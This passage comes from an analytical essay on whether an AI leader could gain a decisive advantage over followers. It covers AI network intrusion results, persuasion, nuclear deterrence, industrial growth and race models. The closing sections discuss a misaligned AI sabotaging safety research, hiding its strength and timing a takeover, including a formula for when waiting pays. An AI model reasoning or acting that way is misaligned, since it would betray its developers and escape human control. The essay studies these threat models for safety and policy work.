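One reader of the review pointed out that ideas run out separately in each field, so a leader might have a "broad" advantage across many capabilities or a "tall" one in a single important capability. A tall advantage could be enough if that capability alone could defeat a rival. It is best to assess each capability separately to see whether it could.

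### Breaking into computer networks

To dominate other states by hacking, a leader would have to break into many well-defended military and government networks at once and keep them out of action while their owners tried to recover them. AI can already break into some simulated networks. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network without human help.

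By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a much harder network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This network had stronger security controls, and its builders had not planted a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes took just over five hours and cost about $50 in computing.

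The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking abilities, suggests why a security team might matter. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all its simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in all its tests of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. But it scored only 52% at evading detection, compared with Sol's 51%. Irregular concluded that the model could be a real danger to real-world systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

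Cyber capability shows no sign of flattening early. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have surpassed earlier projections. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on a version with flaws from the previous three months. The perfect score therefore reflects an old test that had become too easy rather than a ceiling on capability.

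Followers aren't far behind. AISI found in the summer of 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed models by about four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a follower with the newer lag can complete tasks between about a third and a little over half as long as the leader's. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

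Defenders use AI too. Linux developers patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none exploited a new kind of weakness, and many of the attackers used cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). During security tests that summer, models from four leading companies reached real-world systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

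Breaking into one network, even a well-defended one, is far from enough to dominate a state. A state has thousands of networks with different designs, and some of its most important military systems have no connection to the internet. An attack also alerts the victim, who can restore backups, replace equipment or fall back on radio and paper. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's armed forces relied on, and Ukraine kept fighting. Hacking could do far more damage if combined with an invasion, but the leader would need an army to invade.

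In the long run, cyber offence may be one of the better cases for the catch-up argument. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and even a much more capable leader would find it hard to attack a follower whose AI could find nearly all of them. Finding flaws wouldn't protect the follower against stolen passwords or careless employees, and it wouldn't help if the follower's systems were still full of flaws when the leader attacked.

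### Automated research

Research capability would be decisive only indirectly, by giving the leader better hacking tools and weapons or more efficient factories. The leader would probably need AI that can do nearly all the research without people, since human researchers would otherwise still limit its speed. Bostrom's idea that one strong skill can produce the others applies best to research, because a leader with such AI could use that AI to develop whatever other capabilities it lacked.

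The evidence that AI is approaching this level is stronger than the evidence for any other route to dominance except cyber offence. It includes the experiments on research skill, the new proofs, and OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. But real research has no maximum score, and a high score in mathematics is weak evidence of how quickly a leader could develop a new weapon.

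In the comments on Grace's post, Paul Christiano describes how research capability could suddenly change who is powerful. If research by AI went from being a small part of the world's activity to being most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. This would produce a decisive advantage only if the change were fast and unexpected, because people who saw it coming would buy the same resources first. Christiano thought such a surprise fairly unlikely. Companies and governments now openly compete for chips and researchers, so a leader could hardly surprise all of them, except perhaps with how fast its AI improved.

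### Weapons and defences

A leader that wanted to dominate a nuclear power would have to find and disable nearly all of its weapons. Suppose a country has 200 separate launchers and an attack on each has an independent 98% chance of success. The chance that every attack succeeds is under 2%, and on average four launchers survive. Missile defence would also have to be nearly perfect. Aschenbrenner mentions an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. If those missiles had been nuclear, three would have got through.

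This gives followers an advantage that the relative view misses. A follower that is far behind in AI can still deter an attack if just a few of its weapons would survive, so the leader needs an almost perfect attack or defence. The returns to destructive power also diminish early. One hydrogen bomb can destroy a city, so a leader gains little by inventing a bigger one.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome deterrence anyway. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces from inside its territory, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He argues that a couple of years' lead would bring complete dominance.

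Nobody has built any of these technologies, so the evidence comes mostly from the history of military technology. None of them seems to break a law of physics, and countries did become much better at finding submarines during the Cold War. But their rivals responded with quieter submarines, and a follower with capable AI could do the same. Most of Aschenbrenner's examples also require enormous numbers of machines. An AI might design the first drone in a few days, but the leader would still have to manufacture a billion of them without its rival noticing.

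AI could also help with biological weapons. AISI's first trends report found that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Answering expert questions is far from producing a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. An epidemic would be hard to aim, although Aschenbrenner suggests that an attacker could keep the cure for itself. Followers could threaten to use such weapons too, so this capability might make everyone less safe without giving anyone control.

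### Persuasion

A leader might not have to defeat a government if it could win control of one. In the review, Kokotajlo imagines a company using advanced technology to take over the United States government through lobbying and activism, rather than fighting a war against the country. Members of the reading group discussed a similar case from history, in which a few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, partly with superior weapons but also by taking rulers hostage and recruiting local allies. Other readers replied that the allies far outnumbered the Spaniards and that European diseases greatly weakened the empires. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would look for allies too.

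How persuasive an AI would need to be depends on its goal. To win a close election, it might have to change the minds of one or two voters in a hundred. To take control of an army, it would have to persuade particular people to risk their lives. There is much more evidence about the first kind of persuasion. A study by AISI researchers, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to about 50% more persuasive, while making models larger or tailoring messages to the individual had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

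These results suggest that persuasiveness may level off early, at least in single conversations about politics. They are weaker evidence about an AI that spends months advising a president and is usually right, because the trust it earned would give it far more influence than a clever argument would. Followers have some protection, since people get advice from several sources and a rival's AI could point out any manipulation. But if everyone relied on the leader's systems for advice, a small difference in quality could give the leader a great deal of power.

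### Control of industry

The most straightforward route to a decisive advantage is to produce more than everyone else. One reader of the review suggested using this as an upper limit on the lead anyone would need, since an AI that controlled more than half of the world's output could probably win by ordinary military force. This route requires an absolute level of capability, because robots would have to be good enough to run factories and build more robots. Aschenbrenner thinks that economic growth could then reach tens of percent a year and that the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals' within a decade.

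That is plausible if the rivals get no robots of their own. A leader growing 30% a year would, after a decade, be about ten times as large as a rival that started level and grew 3% a year. But if the rival also began growing 30% a year, one year after the leader did, the leader would end up only about 26% larger. An industrial explosion would be much less decisive between two self-improving projects than between one of them and the rest of the world. A leader would have to use its head start to stop the follower's boom, perhaps by taking the minerals, energy or chips the follower needs.

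Christiano's objection to the idea that a small project could take over begins with the size of the world economy. With the 10,000-fold productivity gain that Christiano required, a billion-dollar team would produce about $10 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of world output. With a 1,000-fold gain, Christiano noted, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries. But budgets have grown since 2014, and a project that spends $100 billion a year needs only a hundredfold gain to produce the same $10 trillion.

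Another member of Grace's reading group argued that the project wouldn't need to out-produce everyone, because it could concentrate on defeating the major armies or steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano answered that AI seems better suited to production than to war, which also requires soldiers and equipment. He thought governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's factories than to let it plunder the rest of the world. An advanced AI might do reasonably well against a completely unprepared world, he said, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI seemed close.

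This argument is strong against a company acting alone, but weaker against one backed by a major state. Christiano accepts that a major power could pull far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, and that faster progress would shorten the time needed. A government could supply the soldiers, factories and legal authority that an AI company lacks, or it could take over the company. In either case, the relevant follower is another state, which has an army and probably nuclear weapons.

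In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei gives a more general reason to doubt that intelligence is enough. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a task when everything else stays the same, as economists do with labour and capital. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Likewise, an AI may have to wait for cells to grow, machines to move or people to change a law.

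A simple formula shows what this would do to a lead. Suppose that a project's output in some area rises as a power $\varepsilon$ of its effective compute, with everything else held fixed. Then

$$\frac{\text{leader's output}}{\text{follower's output}} = \left(\frac{\text{leader's compute}}{\text{follower's compute}}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a thousandfold lead in effective compute becomes a 32-fold lead in output. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, it becomes only a twofold lead, and a hundredfold lead in output would take 20 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the follower has, well beyond the 12 orders by which software might still improve. A leader could then be far from the ceiling on compute and still be unable to get decisively ahead in that area. Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$ for weapons or factories, and it probably differs greatly between tasks.

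Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of the obstacles over time, for example by designing better experiments. He guesses that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He also wants a coalition of democracies to use a lead in AI to gain military superiority, so he clearly thinks a lead can matter a great deal.

Amodei's figures imply a speed-up of about tenfold. If military technology advanced at the same pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. That is valuable, but well short of the 30 years that Kokotajlo drew from history. During an intelligence explosion, the same six months could give the leader several hundred times as much effective compute as a follower, or more. A leader that could win by hacking or persuasion might turn much of that advantage directly into power. If it needed large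 numbers of new weapons, how fast its factories could build them would matter more than its software progress.

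## Would followers catch up in time?

A leader that could win by hacking might need only weeks, while one that had to build new weapons might need years. The followers would keep improving in the meantime. Whether they catch up soon enough depends on how long the leader's attack takes, how far behind they are, and how quickly they can build a defence.

### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled this race in a draft paper about whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. The contestants are AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the same arithmetic applies to a company or state that uses AI. Each contestant goes through a *takeoff*, which ends when it is free to act and capable enough to attack or defend. In the model, an attack permanently disempowers any rival without a defence, and a finished defence always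 holds.

Let $u$ be the length of a takeoff, $a$ the time it then takes to attack, $d$ the time it takes to build a defence, and $L$ the follower's lag. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes at $u+a$ and the follower's defence is ready at $L+u+d$. The leader wins if the attack comes first. The takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$a < L + d$$

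Because the follower starts late, it must defend faster than the leader attacks. If the lag is longer than the attack, the leader wins however quick the defence is.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through two cases in which the durations are uncertain and follow bell curves. They give no units, but days will do. The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations:

| Case | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the leader wins |
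|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | nearly 100% |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.3% |

In the bottom row, the follower's defence is ready 12 days before the attack on average. The leader's chance is so low because the durations vary by only a few days. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time were ten days instead of three, it would rise to about 20%.

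Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier. If a leader's rivals were that far behind, it would have at least four months to finish its attack.

### Why takeoff speed drops out, and when it returns

In Bostrom's example, the leader wins because it reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival even starts to accelerate. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree that the shape of the takeoff matters. In their simple model, both contestants' takeoffs last equally long, so a faster takeoff brings the attack and the defence forward by the same amount. How much more capable the leader is also doesn't affect whether an attack succeeds in the model.

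This depends on the follower improving as fast as the leader. If the follower is slower, the extra time adds to its lag. For example, if the leader's takeoff lasts 12 months and the follower moves at 80% of the leader's pace, the follower needs 15 months, which gives the leader three more months for its attack.

Takeoff speed also matters if a more capable attacker has better odds. Under the formula for board-game contests, the leader's chance of success is its share of the two sides' combined capability. On the S-curve used earlier, with a six-month lag, the leader's chance peaks at 99.9%, when it is 870 times as capable as the follower. It falls to 88% when the leader is seven times as capable, and to 58% when it is 1.4 times as capable. A leader that takes too long to prepare could therefore lose most of its advantage, even though the lag is still six months. (Nobody knows whether effective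 compute translates into victory this way.)

In a fuller version of the model, the leader attacks only if it expects to do better than by leaving its rivals alone. Let $W$ be the value it places on winning, $N$ the value of not attacking, and $F$ the value of attacking and failing. An attack is worthwhile if the chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{N-F}{W-F}$$

If winning is worth 100, peace 50 and failure 0, the leader attacks if its chance of winning is above 50%. If failure would bring nuclear retaliation, worth −900, that chance must be above 95%. Under the odds formula, this requires a 19-fold lead in capability, which the leader on the S-curve would have for about two years.

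Beating several rivals is even harder. If five followers are each six months behind and the contests are independent, a leader with a 95% chance of beating each one has only a 77% chance of beating them all. To have a 95% chance of beating all five, it needs about a 99% chance against each. That requires a 99-fold lead, which it would have for only about 1.3 years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that the attacks may take longer if the leader has to divide its resources, and that an AI unsure whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself.

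The two sides could try to make a deal, since fighting would harm both. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that a follower would gain much by making concessions, because the leader could accept them and attack anyway. Each side would also have reasons to mislead the other about its capabilities. However, the leader might keep its word if trade with the follower were valuable enough.

### Where a ceiling could help

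A ceiling can help the follower by slowing the attack or making the defence easier, but it doesn't shorten a fixed lag $L$.

While its AI is still improving, a leader may be able to shorten an attack from a year to a month by waiting for better systems. Once improvement stops, the leader is limited to the attack it can already mount. If that attack takes longer than the lag plus the defence time, the follower is safe from it.

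Defence gets easier if there are only so many flaws for an attacker to exploit. Suppose a follower's network has 100 flaws, and both sides find them at random. If each side has found one and the follower has fixed the one it found, the leader has a 99% chance of getting in. If the follower has fixed 99 and the leader knows of ten, that chance falls to 10%. This fits earlier research cited by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, which suggests that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict when both sides invest little but may lose it as investment grows.

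But defence also requires decisions, and better AI may not speed those up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the last century of technology and politics happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. In a real takeoff, technology would speed up but people wouldn't think any faster, so they and their institutions would have less time to respond. A government that needs two months to approve an emergency defence would still need two months after its engineers get better AI. The leader may have the same problem, unless it is a small group or an AI that doesn't need anyone's approval.

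### How long would robots and factories take?

An attack that needs huge numbers of machines can't be ready until someone has built them. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how quickly advanced AI could expand physical production. They expect this expansion to start after the intelligence explosion and to be slower, partly because factories take time to build and robots improve more slowly than AI software.

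At first, AI would direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better instructions, better management and more people doing manual work could together raise physical output about tenfold. After that, robots would build factories that make more robots. In 2022, American manufacturers' output, minus the cost of materials, was worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment. If all that output went into more factories, the stock of factories could double in about two years, and AI management might cut this to a year or less.

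Growth would then accelerate as people and AI learned to make robots more cheaply. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. The table applies this range to a leader that wants a thousand times as many robots as it started with. It assumes that the first doubling takes a year, each later one is shorter, and the follower starts on the same path six months after the leader.

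| Doublings of the robot stock needed to double its growth rate | Leader's time to a thousandfold increase | Leader's robots relative to the follower's at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 260 times |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 8 times |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 3 times |

The middle row is close to the historical average for the whole economy. In that case, the leader takes more than four years to build its robot army, while the follower gets its own advanced AI after six months. The leader wins the race between attack and defence only if the follower's defence takes longer than 3.9 years. That could happen if the follower also has to build thousands of factories to defend itself, but not if better software or cheap countermeasures are enough.

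The top row is much worse for followers. When growth accelerates that quickly, a six-month lag again becomes an enormous gap, this time in machines. The limit on growth rates could be very high, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. One reader commenting on *The industrial explosion* objects that energy could keep solar-powered factories from doubling so fast. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so the leader would need much better panels or another source of power.

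### Nuclear weapons buy time

A state with nuclear weapons can deter an attack even if it is far behind in AI, so a leader has to spend part of the time in which it could attack finding a way to prevent retaliation.

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, specialists in technology and national security, told 80,000 Hours that they expect nuclear deterrence to survive in most scenarios. The leader could try to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the systems that order a launch, or shoot down the missiles. Each would be extremely difficult, and the leader couldn't rehearse any of them against the real target. Britain's submarines carry sealed letters that may tell their commanders to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. Even a defence against North Korea's small arsenal might cost the United States $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

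The rival can also respond without equally good AI, by putting netting over roads, building decoys and moving its launchers faster. According to Winter-Levy, the outcome depends on whether the leader turns AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rival adapts. The rival would see the leader filling the ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors, and would have time to respond. But a leader that suddenly gets much better at analysing satellite images it already has might gain an advantage that nobody else notices. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was at times surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in one strike.

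By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the obstacle to a disarming strike is cost rather than physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A leader could then afford large networks of radar satellites to find submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

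The numbers don't quite support this. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor's price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Pimpale gets a clear advantage for the defence only by assuming a price of $100,000. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending, so eliminating those costs would make the companies' products two to three times cheaper. Larger savings would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale has some evidence that this is possible. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand.

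Even if Pimpale is right about costs, the leader would have to keep its AI advantage while it built the satellites and interceptors. A follower six months behind would have the same design tools long before that work was finished. Pimpale's argument is much stronger against a nuclear power with no advanced AI, or one many years behind. Pimpale also suggests that such a state could sabotage the leader's AI training, but only before the lead becomes overwhelming.

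Followers can strengthen deterrence in riskier ways. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that states could let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically if nobody stops them. A desperate state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. These measures would keep the leader from attacking safely but would also make accidental nuclear war more likely.

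The fear of falling behind is dangerous in itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, so two sides could go to war with each expecting to win. They report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligent attacker, but add that states might still be quick to strike in a crisis if they feared losing their deterrent. A follower might attack while it is still behind because it doesn't believe it will catch up in time.

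Deterrence also protects only what a state would risk nuclear war to keep. Goldstein and Salib expect that even if rivals kept working nuclear deterrents, a leader could win proxy wars and expand its influence elsewhere. A follower could be safe from invasion and still lose access to the chips, minerals and markets it needs to keep up.

### Catching up too late

A follower might eventually match the leader's technology and still have no chance of becoming its equal, because the leader could already have disabled the follower or taken most of the resources.

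A leader could sabotage a follower repeatedly, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the contest as a single attack. If each operation takes a month to prepare and sets the follower back by two months of progress, the follower loses ground overall and would never catch up, even if the leader stopped improving.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a leader that attacks nobody. Once AI and robots can do most work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce still more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

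$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

where $Y$ is a country's output, $Y_0$ its starting output and $k$ a constant. A larger economy grows faster, so its share keeps rising. But a country with less than half of world output can't outgrow everyone else this way, because the others can trade with each other and grow as one larger economy.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought thinks AI could raise that share above half, much as Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

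A ceiling on world output could stop a small lead from turning into economic dominance. Under Forethought's equation, a bloc that starts with 51% of world output has to grow about 2,400-fold to reach 99%, while one that starts with 70% has to grow only about 74-fold. If growth depended mainly on energy, the 51% bloc would reach 99% only near the end of the roughly 3,000-fold increase that Forethought considers possible with solar power on Earth.

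Forethought's main doubt is whether the leader could keep its technology to itself. Much of the world's manufacturing is outside the United States, so an American AI company would earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories, but the robots would then be in Germany. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort and cost the leader income. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that spying and leaks would drop sharply once AI did the research, because no humans would know the important secrets. The commenter thinks even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a good argument that methods could stay secret, but robots in foreign factories would still spread the technology.

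A single company would have even less time. Forethought imagines a company with $1 trillion of factories and robots and nine months before its rivals catch up. To outgrow the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital elsewhere, it would have to double its own every month. Forethought originally thought this unlikely because it expected each doubling to take about a year, which would mean nine years in total. It now considers faster doublings more plausible if software improves dramatically first. In the RAND simulations, leads that grew to a hundredfold income gap also typically took about ten years to do so.

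Forethought agrees that a country with 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and that the others would then catch up. But it makes an exception for a country that claimed 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead. That country could keep its share after everyone had the same technology, and with most of the Sun's energy, its economy would be far larger than any that stayed on Earth.

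Forethought leaves open whether a country with, say, 60% of world output could take more than 90% of these resources. If the resources go to whoever reaches them first, the answer depends on how the follower's lag compares with the time space industry takes to double. Suppose two countries start equally large space industries six months apart, and both grow until they have claimed everything. If their industries double every year, the leader ends up with 59%. If they double every month, it gets 98%. A follower with identical technology can therefore stay behind permanently because it started six months late.

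MacAskill and Moorhouse count the race for space resources among the decisions that would be hard to reverse. States could agree on how to divide these resources before anyone can reach them.

A leader might also choose not to use its advantage. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls it implausible that several groups could each hold a decisive advantage at different times without any of them making its position permanent. But the United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, which Lalwani and Winter-Levy attribute partly to ethics and public opinion. Whether a future leader would show the same restraint depends on who or what that leader is.

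### If the leader is a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it, might not share such scruples. It might also have a reason to attack early, since, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out, a rival the leader spares could later overtake it and attack. If the AI expects rivals to catch up, it may decide that its chances of success will never be better than they are now.

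But the AI might wait. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional company whose misaligned AI wants power but knows it can't overpower the company, let alone humanity. It usually does what people ask, occasionally sabotages safety research, and never attempts a takeover. Within a year, a more capable model replaces it and does take over. Waiting didn't give the earlier AI a better chance later, because it expected to be obsolete by then.

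A simple comparison shows what this AI has to weigh. Let $p$ be its chance of success now, $P$ its chance later, and $s$ the chance that it can still act by then. If failing costs the same at either time, waiting makes sense roughly when

$$sP > p$$

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding now and a 30% chance later, the AI should wait if its chance of remaining in a position to act, $s$, is more than about 3%. If its successor would have different goals, $s$ might be close to zero. The AI could then risk an early attack, try to pass its goals on to its successor, or, as Redwood Research proposes, accept a deal to help the humans in return for something it wants.

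Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that people and an AI may be unable to agree on a lasting peace because the AI will be more powerful next year and could then demand new terms. This gives people a reason to act before the AI gets stronger, and gives the AI a reason to hide its strength until then. A misaligned leader is in the opposite position toward a follower that is catching up, because its advantage over that rival is shrinking even as its power relative to humanity grows.

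A ceiling could decide which of these pressures is stronger. While the leader's progress is accelerating, waiting improves its odds against both people and rival AIs. Once its progress slows, waiting helps it less against people and lets rival AIs catch up. On the S-curve, its odds against a follower start to fall well before the plateau. Signs of a plateau might therefore prompt a misaligned leader to attack, though it might hold off if it couldn't tell a plateau from a temporary pause or didn't know whether another project was secretly ahead.

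### Four cases

The outcome depends on where the decisive threshold is and how long the attack takes. In the table, a fast attack takes less time than the follower's lag plus its defence time, and a slow attack takes more.

| Decisive threshold | Attack | What convergence does |
|---|---|---|
| Far below the ceiling | Fast | Nothing. The leader can win while the level gap is still widening. |
| Far below the ceiling | Slow | Little at first. The follower has time to build a defence even while the gap is widening. Convergence helps later if the leader needs a large margin. |
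| Just below the ceiling | Fast | It saves the follower only if the leader needs a large margin. If passing the threshold is enough, the leader can win with a small lead. |
| Just below the ceiling | Slow | It gives the follower its best chance, provided the leader hasn't already disabled it or taken the resources it needs. |
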